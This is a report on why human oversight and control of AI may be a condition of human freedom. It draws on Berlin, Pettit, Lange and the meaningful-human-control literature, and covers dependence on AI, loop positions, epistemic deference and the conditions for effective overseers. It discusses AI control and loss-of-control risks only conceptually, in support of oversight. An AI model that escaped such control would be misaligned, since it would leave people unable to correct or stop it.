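# Human Oversight and Control of AI as a Condition of Human Freedom

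## Dependence on AI, and what oversight and control mean

Human oversight and control of artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways people monitor AI systems, set their aims and limits, and correct or stop them when something goes wrong. Engineers and regulators mostly treat oversight and control as safety measures. There is also a political case that people in a society that relies on AI are no longer free if they cannot hold AI systems to account or change what the systems do, however well those systems perform.

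The words in that argument can mean different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares online communities that have formed around AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. People in all of these communities talked about human control. In communities where members were putting agents to work, they meant restrictions on what an agent may do, while in the more social ones they meant legitimacy, identity and accountability. So the terms need defining first, starting with dependence.

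### How use becomes dependence

A town office might start using an AI system to translate its letters to residents. At first, the office's two translators check the drafts. Then one retires and the office does not replace her, the other moves to different work, and the contract with an outside agency lapses. Colleagues redesign the housing forms on the assumption that any letter can go out in nine languages the same afternoon. Nobody has decided to depend on the system, but if the supplier doubles the price or shuts the service down, the office cannot return to its old way of working because it no longer has translators or an agency contract.

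Adopting an AI tool is easy to reverse, but rebuilding the alternative after it has been run down is hard. A society is AI-dependent when it has run down alternatives so widely that its work, services or government would fail or sharply worsen without its AI systems.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. No provider publishes a total across platforms, so the estimate presumably relies on companies' own figures; OpenAI alone claims close to a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. At least 24% of adults in the United States use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and about a third of teachers reported using AI as of 2024. AI developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI. However, a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

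All of these figures measure how much people use AI. Someone who chats with an AI system every week might lose very little by stopping, and the panel doesn't estimate what would stop working without these systems. The coding figure comes closest to showing dependence, since a company that gets three quarters of its new code from AI would surely slow down without it, though its programmers could presumably still write the code themselves.

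There is reason to expect that using AI will lead to dependence on it. The panel compares AI with electricity, which reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. It expects the benefits of AI to require the same kind of rebuilding. If that is right, an organisation can get the full benefit of AI only by reorganising in ways that make the AI hard to remove. Dependence would then be part of using AI successfully rather than a sign of carelessness.

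A society that depends on AI can also lose the people able to do the work without it. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, according to the research the panel draws on, while Danish data show almost no effect. It is too early to say which pattern will hold. If the American pattern holds and AI is the cause, fewer beginners will learn the work that someone would have to do if the systems failed.

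Countries can become dependent in the same way, and the problem is worse because the supplier is abroad. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United Nations panel finds that most member states rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and it mentions the coercive power of a supplier who can withdraw computing support. Models that anyone can download and run ease this problem because the producer cannot revoke access to them, but the producer also cannot step in when someone misuses them.

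### Oversight, control and delegation

Oversight means that people watch what an AI system does and can notice and report faults. Control is people's actual power to set the system's aims and limits, change its course and stop it. Oversight is one part of control, because people need to see what a system is doing in order to direct it. A nurse who watches an automatic infusion pump and can phone a doctor has oversight of the pump, while control belongs to whoever can change the dose or switch the pump off.

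Much of the literature draws the line between oversight and control differently. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people both monitor a system and intervene in it, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the International AI Safety Report of 2025, Bengio and colleagues instead treat intervention as part of control, which they define as the ability to exercise oversight and to "adjust or halt" a system that acts in unwanted ways. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adopts this definition. The labels matter less than the fact that people can monitor a system without having the power to change what it does. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but leaves them unable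 to prevent it.

A person who delegates a task to an AI system still decides what to do with the result and can take the task back. A housing officer who asks for summaries of 400 applications has delegated in this sense. Suppose she then asks for a ranking and, after a few months of finding no reason to disagree with it, the office starts offering flats to whoever ranks first. The decision has now passed to the software, though the software itself may not have changed. For this reason, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The line between recommendation and decision is the easiest of the three to cross unnoticed, because a reviewer only has to stop disagreeing with the recommendations.

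Transferring decisions that govern a society to AI, such as how it allocates public housing or whom its police investigate, is a handover in the sense that bears on freedom. (Engineers often use the word for the reverse. Gaube and colleagues, for example, use it for the moment when a person takes over from a failing system.) A delegated task can gradually become a handover as people delegate more of it for convenience, which is why *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts the choice of where AI may enter a safety-critical decision before the design of human supervision.

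### In, on and over the loop

Writers on supervision usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces a result and acts on it. The metaphor is vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with the causal question of whether the process needs the person to produce a result. One of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, covers all three usual positions.

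When a car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, the driver is in the loop, a position Baum and Laux call a gate. When the same car picks its own route around traffic and continues unless the driver overrules it, the driver is on the loop, as a switch. The car's emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to step in, but the driver can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, review how it has behaved, and adjust it again. This puts the driver over the loop, where a person sets the goals and limits and reviews the overall results.

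The positions differ in what happens if the driver falls asleep. Under one, the car does not change lanes, under another it chooses a route, and under the third the brake works within the limits he set last month.

Usage varies most for the third position. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as a special, "anticipatory" kind of being on the loop, while *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists a similar model called "human in command". The first two positions are one level apart on an older scale of automation, where a computer that acts only if a person approves stands just below one that gives the person a limited time to object. A person's silence blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second, which Baum and Laux argue is a difference in kind.

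None of this determines how much control a person has. A clerk who signs every form without reading it is in the loop, because nothing happens without the signature, but has little control over the outcome. A driver who sets the sensitivity of the brake may affect the car's behaviour more than one who approves forty separate actions on the way to work. But oversight from a distance can come too late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a study in which tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Review of this kind can improve later answers, but by the time a tutor finds a wrong answer, the student has already read it.

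### From Wiener's warning to official principle

The worry that people will intervene too late is one of the oldest in the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. Checkers programs were already evidence against this, because after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them.

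Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine because of its speed alone, even if it was no more intelligent than they were. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism may be too late to matter. An owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch does not solve this problem, because the people in charge may be able to turn the machine off but not know when to do it. Wiener compared their position to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

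Norbert Wiener's evidence was thin by present standards, mostly board games and fables, and he wrote more about disaster than liberty. He came closest to discussing liberty in a remark on slavery. Masters want slaves who are both intelligent and wholly obedient, he wrote, but the two do not go together. He thought many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their Roman owners.

The idea took more than half a century to become an official principle, and its progress was less smooth than its present standing suggests. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and freedom and autonomy in only 34, while human oversight is not among the eleven principles the researchers identified. Their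 sorting may partly explain its absence, since a demand for human control can easily be filed under "responsibility", but it is still hard to read the count as a consensus.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, made "human agency and oversight" a separate requirement. The EU's AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) treats human agency and oversight as a key requirement common to various AI policies.

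By 2026 the principle had the backing of the United Nations, whose Global Digital Compact calls for human oversight of technology. Launching the scientific panel's report in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that as long as countries have no common rules for AI, each advance in the technology leaves governments and citizens with less influence over where it leads (United Nations, 2026). The panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement. It also notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define those thresholds themselves, without outside verification. The principle remains contested, as a statement by the EU's advisers and a dispute among AI companies in November 2026 show.

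### The claim and its two readings

This report examines the claim that people in a society that depends on AI stay free only if AI remains answerable to human judgement and under human control.

If people can do without an AI system, they can stop using it, which gives them a crude but real form of control. They lose this control when they depend on the system. They can still switch it off, but if doing so would close the hospitals, nobody will, and threatening to do so will not sway the supplier. People then need a way to change what the system does while it keeps running.

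Taken literally, "only if" means that people cannot be free without human control of AI. This is easily confused with the claim that human control is enough to make people free, which is much harder to defend. A government with complete control of its AI systems can use them to watch its whole population, and the United Nations panel warns that AI already allows monitoring on that scale. People under such surveillance are not free, even though humans control the system. What control contributes to freedom must therefore depend on who holds it and whom they answer to.

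That example doesn't refute the necessary reading, but the emergency brake raises a separate problem for it. The driver has no say when the brake acts, yet this doesn't make him less free. So the claim has to identify which decisions people must control, or what kind of power over them they must have, rather than require control over everything an AI system does. It also has to explain why losing that power would make people unfree even if the system went on treating them well. Whether it would depends partly on what freedom is. A system that treats people well but that nobody can overrule may take no freedom from them if freedom means being left alone, but it does if freedom means having no master.

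## Why human freedom might require control over AI

Suppose a city's benefits office lets an AI system make all its decisions. The system checks each claim against tax and medical records, applies the rules, and usually pays within two days. It awards the right amount to everyone who qualifies, refuses everyone who doesn't, and treats similar cases alike more reliably than the staff ever did. But claimants cannot ask for reasons or appeal, and officials can neither overturn the system's decisions nor change how it makes them.

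No real office works this well. Critics of automated decisions usually point to mistakes and bias, which a better system would fix. This office makes no mistakes, so any remaining complaint must be about the loss of control itself. Whether any complaint remains depends on what freedom is. It could mean being left alone, living by one's own judgement, having no master, or sharing in making the rules, and each definition leads to a different judgement of the office.

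### Freedom as non-interference

*Two Concepts of Liberty*, by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958), gives the best-known account of freedom as being left alone. Berlin called this "negative" liberty and measured it by the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people. A man who cannot read because he is blind lacks an ability, but it would be odd to call him unfree. A man too poor to buy bread is unfree only if other people's arrangements keep him poor. An argument for controlling AI could start from this account of freedom.

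1. People are free to the extent that others do not obstruct what they could otherwise do.
2. If people lose control of the AI systems they depend on, those systems, or whoever uses them, will obstruct people more.
3. So people who lose control of these systems will lose freedom.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is a prediction. It may be a good one, but it is false in the case of the benefits office. A man with a back injury has, if anything, more options than before, because he gets his money in two days and can pay his rent, where he used to wait six weeks for a clerk.

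The man has lost the option of appealing, and Berlin mentions access to the courts among the things that poverty can keep from people. But Berlin also thought that the extent of someone's liberty depends on how much each possibility matters in their life. An appeal against a decision that is already right would gain him nothing.

Berlin accepted this kind of result. He wrote that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a wide area of liberty, and thought that creative people and minorities may have suffered less persecution in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" are separate questions, and negative liberty concerns only the second. The benefits system resembles such a despot, though its authority is limited to a narrow area.

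It is less clear whether a machine can interfere with anyone on this account. Berlin says that coercion implies deliberate interference by human beings, but he also says that oppression depends on the part other people play in frustrating one's wishes, "with or without the intention of doing so". If only deliberate acts counted, a wrongful refusal that no human intended would not take away anyone's freedom, and an office could stop interfering with people by automating its refusals. The wider reading, which includes unintended interference, is more plausible because people set up the automated system.

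### Freedom as personal autonomy

Berlin's other concept, "positive" liberty, begins with the wish to be one's own master and to decide things oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* uses doors to compare the two concepts. Negative liberty is about how many doors are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right ones for the right reasons.

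For Immanuel Kant, a will was autonomous when it followed a law that it gave itself through reason. External control cannot take this autonomy away, since even a prisoner can will what reason requires. Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment is more relevant to AI. In it, he criticises people who let a book do their understanding, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, to spare themselves the trouble of thinking. Later accounts of autonomy are mostly about running one's own life in this everyday sense. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Krook defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's life from one's own motives and without external control. He adds the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that autonomous people act on desires they want to have.

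1. People are free to the extent that they form their own judgements about how to live and can act on them.
2. When an AI system settles matters that shape people's lives, and they cannot question or change what it does, their judgement no longer affects those matters.
3. People who seldom use their judgement gradually lose it.
4. So people who lose control of AI lose freedom.

The strength of this argument depends mainly on premise 2 and on how much of a person's life the systems decide. A clerk used to decide whether the man with the back injury qualified for benefit, so he never had that decision to lose, but he has lost the chance to argue his case and to hear a reason he could weigh. The officials have lost more, since judging claims was their work. These losses are real but modest, and a person can direct his own life well while a faultless system calculates his rent support.

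The losses grow as such systems spread. Krook imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts in humanity's best interests but takes over decisions for the whole species. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot manage their own affairs. People could then either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AI. Krook calls this an existential risk because people without autonomy would survive only as lesser beings. The term usually refers to extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

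His case rests on four assumptions: people have free will, and no reward can adequately compensate for losing their autonomy; AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks; people will hand over decisions to AI until it is illogical to make their own; and institutions will then come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

The claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is the hardest to defend. Krook supports it with the example of the "happy slave", a figure from the propaganda of slave owners in the American South, and argues that people in captivity cannot be truly happy. This is a good answer to the slave owners, but it undermines the thought experiment, because the example of a secretly miserable slave cannot show that losing autonomy harms someone who is content.

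Berlin's position is easier to defend. He thought people could rightly give up some freedom for justice or for the happiness of others, but he wrote that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". On his view, any reduction in freedom is a loss, and whether it amounts to a catastrophe depends on how much freedom people lose and what they get in return.

### Freedom as non-domination

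The ancient Romans had a different explanation of why a contented slave is unfree, the political philosopher Philip Pettit told Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. They pictured a slave whose master is gentle, lets him do more or less as he likes, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. Nobody interferes with this slave, but he acts as he wishes only because his master allows it. Pettit sees the same complaint in the American colonies of the 1760s, after the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonists, but declared that it kept the right to tax them as it wished.

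Pettit belongs to a school of philosophers called republicans, after the Roman republic, who define freedom as having no master. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit 1996) defines domination as the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that another person is in a position to make. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The choices that matter most are the "basic liberties", such as managing one's own affairs, speaking to others, moving house and getting hold of material resources. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom if they are secure enough in these choices to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

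1. People are unfree if an agent has unchecked power to interfere in their basic liberties, even if it never does so.
2. When an AI system decides matters on which those liberties depend, the system itself or whoever directs it has such a power.
3. Only the people subject to the system, or someone who answers to them, can check that power.
4. So people who have no control over the system, directly or through someone answerable to them, are unfree, however well it treats them.

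The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which a defender of non-interference would reject. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has criticised republicans on the ground that someone who has never suffered interference might seem to be complaining about a mere possibility. Pettit replies by distinguishing the possibility that somebody will acquire power over a person from the possibility that somebody who already has that power will use it. The first is only a risk. But an employer who can already dismiss a worker for her political opinions has power over her now, even if he is tolerant and unlikely to dismiss her.

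On this view, there is a great deal wrong with the benefits office, because a power that nobody can check could stop the man's rent money tomorrow. Like the kindly master, it has never interfered, but it still could. The man therefore has a reason to avoid anything he suspects the system might hold against him, so the office fails the eyeball test.

Pettit also has a test for decisions that go against people. Citizens should share control of public decisions equally enough that people who lose have good reason to think it was just tough luck, and that no hostility or indifference was needed to produce the result. A woman whose claim the system correctly refuses has met with no ill will, but she has to take the system's fairness on trust because she has no share in controlling it. Pettit lists the courts, the media and the streets as places where people can contest what a government does,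 but the officials in this office could not change anything in response to a protest.

In *Digital Domination*, the political theorist Matthew David Hamilton (2025) argues that AI already dominates people through targeted advertising and social media. The algorithms behind these can shape what people do and think, and users have little power over the algorithms or their developers. The algorithms also let company executives and foreign actors influence elections. The companies work across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them.

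Hamilton's examples vary in strength. One is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. He has adjusted his behaviour to a power he can't hold to account, which is Hamilton's point, but the stakes are small. Pettit himself thinks people may not need protection against trivial penalties. The influence on elections is more serious, as is a benefits system that determines whether people can pay for food.

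### Freedom as collective self-government

In a 1962 television interview, which appears with the drafts of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that people govern themselves only if the source of authority lies "in me – or in us". If it lies in us, freedom is something the members of a society have together. Jean-Jacques Rousseau saw freedom this way, and thought that people remain free when they obey laws they have given themselves.

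1. The members of a society are free only if they jointly make the rules they live under and can remake them.
2. People make rules partly by applying them, because a general rule leaves open what it means in particular cases.
3. If nobody can change how an AI system applies the rules, the members of the society cannot remake that part of them.
4. So when they lose control of the system they lose some of their freedom.

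The argument depends on premise 2. The law might grant a benefit to anyone "unable to work", but someone has to decide whether this includes a man who can sit at a desk for three hours a day. A system that decides thousands of such questions has made much of the policy. Pettit similarly argues that constitutions and statutes define the basic liberties only in outline, and that judges have to keep making them specific.

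If the city council can still amend the rules, and the system follows the new version, residents keep much of their power even though no official can change individual decisions. If the council can't amend them, residents lose more freedom, because they live under rules that nobody can repeal. This is true even if the system decides well under the present rules, since residents may come to want different ones.

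### Can a machine be a master?

Unlike the kindly master, a benefits system may have no will. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose 2022 essay "Rule by Automation" Hamilton discusses, argue that government by algorithm could even reduce domination. They reason that algorithms have no will or intentions, leave officials less discretion, and keep mood, hunger and pride out of decisions. A claimant would then no longer depend on the temper of a clerk or anyone else.

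Kolodny's work suggests a related doubt. He thinks people object to having a master mainly because it ranks them below another person, and that it is a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state. If that is right, it would presumably also be a category mistake to rank anyone below software. The woman whose claim was refused might then have less to complain about than if an official had refused it.

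One answer is that people exercise power through the machine. Sparks and Jayaram accept that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, because otherwise the algorithm may simply carry out its creators' will. Similarly, someone installed the benefits system and decided that claimants could not appeal. If the city can still replace the system, the city has power over the claimants, and they have no way to check how it uses that power.

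If nobody can replace or redirect the system, the only possible master is the system itself. Pettit defines an agent as something that can reliably achieve a goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He was writing about groups of people, and he counts a team of lifeguards with a plan for each kind of emergency as an agent. He says the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI system that reads claims and decides who gets paid seems at least as much of an agent as the lifeguard team. But Pettit also thinks an agent must be aware of its power to interfere in order to dominate anyone, and what would count as awareness in an AI system is an open question.

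So the objection partly succeeds. If no person can direct the benefits system, and the system isn't the kind of agent that can dominate, the claimants have no master, and the argument from non-domination doesn't apply to them. The argument from self-government still applies, because residents who cannot change the rules no longer govern themselves, whether or not anyone is stopping them.

### Bridges, doctors and brakes

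People can depend on many things they do not control without being less free, as drivers do when they cross a bridge designed by engineers they have never met. Brian Patrick Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, accepts that people need fire and electricity, but he thinks depending on machines for intelligence is different. When one person delegates a job to another, somebody still knows how to do it and can explain it, which may not be true if the job goes to an AI system. People who depended on AI in this way would still choose their goals but would have no means of their own to reach them. Green calls them "enslaved masters", after a reading of Hegel in which a master who can achieve nothing without his slave's work is in effect a slave too.

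This explains why depending on AI could be risky, but it doesn't quite show that dependence is a loss of freedom. Most people cannot grow their own food or set a broken leg, yet they are not slaves to farmers and surgeons. Pettit's account handles these cases better. He says that freedom requires "independency", meaning not depending on another's will, and he avoids the word "independence" because it suggests self-sufficiency. Depending on a bridge is compatible with this kind of freedom because a bridge has no will. A surgeon does have a will, but her patients can refuse treatment, see another surgeon, complain to a regulator or sue. If they could do none of these things, even an excellent surgeon would be in the position of the kindly master. People can depend on doctors and stay free because doctors face the kind of checks that the benefits office has abolished.

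The comparison also limits what people have to control. The emergency brake leaves the driver free because it works within limits he has set and stops him only from hitting things. Interference on a person's own terms need not make him less free. Pettit's example, which Hamilton quotes, is an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drink. Freedom requires citizens to have control over systems that could interfere with their basic liberties or that determine the rules they live under, but it does not require them to supervise every spam filter.

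### Delegation as a free choice

People can also choose to hand over decisions. Someone who lets an AI system manage his savings and plan his meals has exercised his freedom, and stopping him would interfere with it.

Green answers that choosing a life of dependence on AI "is no excuse". He argues that if we saw someone selling himself into slavery, we would owe it to him to stop him, and that people who drift into dependence have not given informed consent anyway. Pettit similarly told Mounk in an interview that a contract signed five years ago cannot justify a relationship in which one party now dominates the other.

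The comparison with slavery fits only delegation that people cannot take back. Someone who can dismiss his AI adviser tomorrow has kept control of it. But delegation can become irreversible without anyone deciding this, as in the town office that gradually lost its translators. Agreeing to each step therefore doesn't amount to agreeing to the result. Even so, Green's remedy would mean stopping adults, for their own good, from using AI, which comes close to Berlin's main fear about positive liberty. He feared that rulers would claim to know what people really want, and override what they say they want in the name of their freedom.

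The case for limiting delegation is stronger when the delegation binds other people. The office chose the benefits system for the claimants, and they cannot take their claims anywhere else.

### Deferring to the better judge

The hardest objection is that it may be unreasonable to want control over something that judges better than people do. If the benefits system is more accurate than any official, an official who overrules it will usually make things worse. Krook expects this reasoning to lead people to give up their autonomy. The philosopher Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines whether the reasoning is sound.

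Lange starts with "epistemic authorities", people or systems much better placed than oneself to find the truth about some subject. Preemptionism is the view that someone who recognises such an authority should replace their own reasons with its verdict rather than weigh the two together. The usual argument for this view is based on the authority's track record.

Suppose that an AI system deciding benefits claims gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, that an experienced official gets 80 right, and that their mistakes are independent. On average they will disagree about 23 claims, and the system will be right about 19 of those and the official about 4. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, she will correct 4 wrong decisions and reverse 19 right ones. To improve on the system, she has to be able to tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

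Lange has three objections to preemptionism, and he thinks all three are more serious for AI than for human experts. An AI system's good record can lead people to assume wrongly that the system has already considered everything they know. The system also gives few signs of failing, because it doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a person might, so people who rely on it may not notice that it is misleading them. And many systems don't give reasons in the way people do. A doctor who drops her own reasoning and adopts an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any grounds for what she believes.

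He proposes treating the system's output as one strong reason among others. People should normally defer to a reliable system, but they should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- they have a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

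An official in the benefits office might know that a clinic lost its records in a flood, so its patients look healthier on file than they are. That would probably be one of her 4 claims.

Lange says people should defer in every other case, so in practice his view is closer to preemptionism than it first appears. He argues that his view still supports human control, because someone has to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He also thinks few current AI systems are reliable enough to defer to on these terms, although some narrow, clinically tested systems for reading medical images come close.

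This is a good argument for control today, but it depends on people being able to spot failures that the system misses. The argument would weaken if AI systems became better at detecting their own errors. The imaginary benefits office makes no errors, but nobody could know that this was still true without some way of checking.

A more durable reply is that believing a judgement is correct is different from having to obey it. A patient can be sure that her doctor is right and still refuse the operation. An official could accept the system's answer on every claim for years, with good reason, and still keep the power to overrule it. Lange discusses whether to believe a statement, such as that a claimant meets the criteria for benefit. A perfect record on such questions doesn't show that the criteria are right, and residents can reasonably disagree about that.

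### Necessary for some kinds of freedom, sufficient for none

Someone who cares only about non-interference has no reason in principle to insist on human control over AI. They might want it as a precaution, but they would have to give it up if an uncontrolled system interfered with people less. Personal autonomy, however, requires that people have a say in controlling the systems that direct their lives. If an official can overrule an AI benefits system but never listens to claimants, the claimants' judgement counts for no more than it would without the official.

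The case for control is strongest if freedom means non-domination or self-government, and these call for different kinds of control. To avoid domination, the woman with the refused claim needs a way to challenge the decision before someone who can change it. To govern themselves, residents need a way to change the rules. An office could provide either without the other, and powers that exist only on paper would secure neither kind of freedom. Santoni de Sio's *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* covers both domination by algorithms and "meaningful human control", or control that is real and not just formal.

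Human control is not sufficient for freedom under any conception of it. The kindly master, for example, is human and fully in control, and so is a government that uses its own AI systems to watch a whole population. An elected government can also interfere a great deal in people's lives, and a company can manipulate its customers with a system it completely controls.

Kolodny, drawing on work by Thomas Simpson, argues that giving control to the people as a whole would not solve the problem, because a people powerful enough to check the state would be powerful enough to dominate each of its members. Pettit replies that the people can be more like his lifeguards, with a limited set of agreed responses, such as voting governments out and challenging laws under the constitution. They need not be able to form and carry out any plan they like. He presents this as a sketch to show that the idea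 is coherent, and says he is not demonstrating that it would work.

If Pettit is right, how the public controls AI matters as much as whether it does. An authority with open-ended power to direct every AI system would be a new master, even if it acted in the people's name. Limited powers to inspect a system, contest its decisions, change its rules and stop it would be safer, if the people who depend on the system share those powers.

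## The conditions under which people control an AI system

People who demand that AI be "subject to human rationality" presumably want a system to do what they have good reason to make it do, and to change when those reasons change. This takes more than the power to inspect, change or stop the system, which is little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. But it can't require a person to think through every output, since there would be little point in having the system if people had to redo its work.

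### Digital humanism

The philosopher Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Weidenfeld defend this demand in *Digital Humanism* (2022) by arguing that software only simulates human abilities, so only people can give reasons and weigh them against each other. They reject the idea that software really makes decisions and pursues goals. They suspect that people will one day see that idea as a modern form of animism, the belief that lifeless things have souls. They call their position friendly to technology, but they oppose it to a "Silicon Valley ideology" that starts with improving human life and ends with leaving humans behind.

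If this view is right, when a hospital lets software rank its patients, the decision-makers are still people. They chose how the software ranks patients, perhaps without noticing, and they remain responsible for it. The view usefully corrects talk of what "the algorithm decided", but it doesn't explain how those people could direct the software in practice. It would also be weakened if machines turned out to weigh reasons. An account of control would be stronger if it held whether or not they do.

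### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The principle was popular, but nobody had a detailed theory of what made control meaningful. Armed forces commonly required only that an operator be somewhere in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* recounts that critics thought this far too loose, because operators have little time and incomplete information, and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

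*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility to the control of AI. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house, because his reasons have no effect on what he does. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she knew what she was relying on. The paper treats an AI system as part of the way its users decide, and derives two conditions for controlling it.

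The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons changed, its behaviour would change too, much as the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system has to track the facts in this way as well as people's reasons, since a weapon can't act on its commander's wish to spare children if it can't recognise a child.

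The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when something goes wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

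Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that control can work at a distance, but doubt that current procedures ensure it. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that particular place and whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and an order to take responsibility doesn't give anyone the ability to judge this.

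This is an unusual use of the word "control". *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* notes that engineers usually ask how much, and how well, a controller can act on a system, whereas in this theory control is a matter of how closely the system's behaviour follows the controller's reasons. Control in this sense doesn't depend on whether machines can think. A machine that followed its own reasons instead of ours would be outside human control, even if its reasons were excellent.

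### From conditions to design

An engineer who reads that a system must respond to relevant moral reasons will not know what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore derive four properties that designers can work on:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays inside it. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving may operate, and the moral version adds the situations in which a system ought not to be used even though it would function. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is no part of its proper use.
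- People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A car is dangerous if the driver thinks the software is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge.
- People's responsibility does not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority does not exceed their ability to use it. Giving a driver the final say over a car is not enough if she has stopped paying attention or forgotten how to drive.
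- Explicit links connect the system's actions to human decisions. People know they are responsible when they make a decision that shapes the system, and afterwards anyone investigating an outcome can find the decisions that led to it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the last property may demand more than tracing does, because it requires records that others can inspect. These records matter most when many people and several machines have contributed to an outcome and each person can blame another person or a machine. They argue that a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four might still fall short.

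These properties describe the whole arrangement of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe the person overseeing the system. They take the overseer's main job to be reducing risk, and they count the power to intervene as part of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to affect what happens (causal power), access to the relevant knowledge (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

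Someone has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would avert it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. A person may lose it through exhaustion, or because the work is too dull to hold anyone's attention, such as watching a fleet of driverless cars. A person with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions might have power, knowledge and self-control, but use them to mark down applicants of colour.

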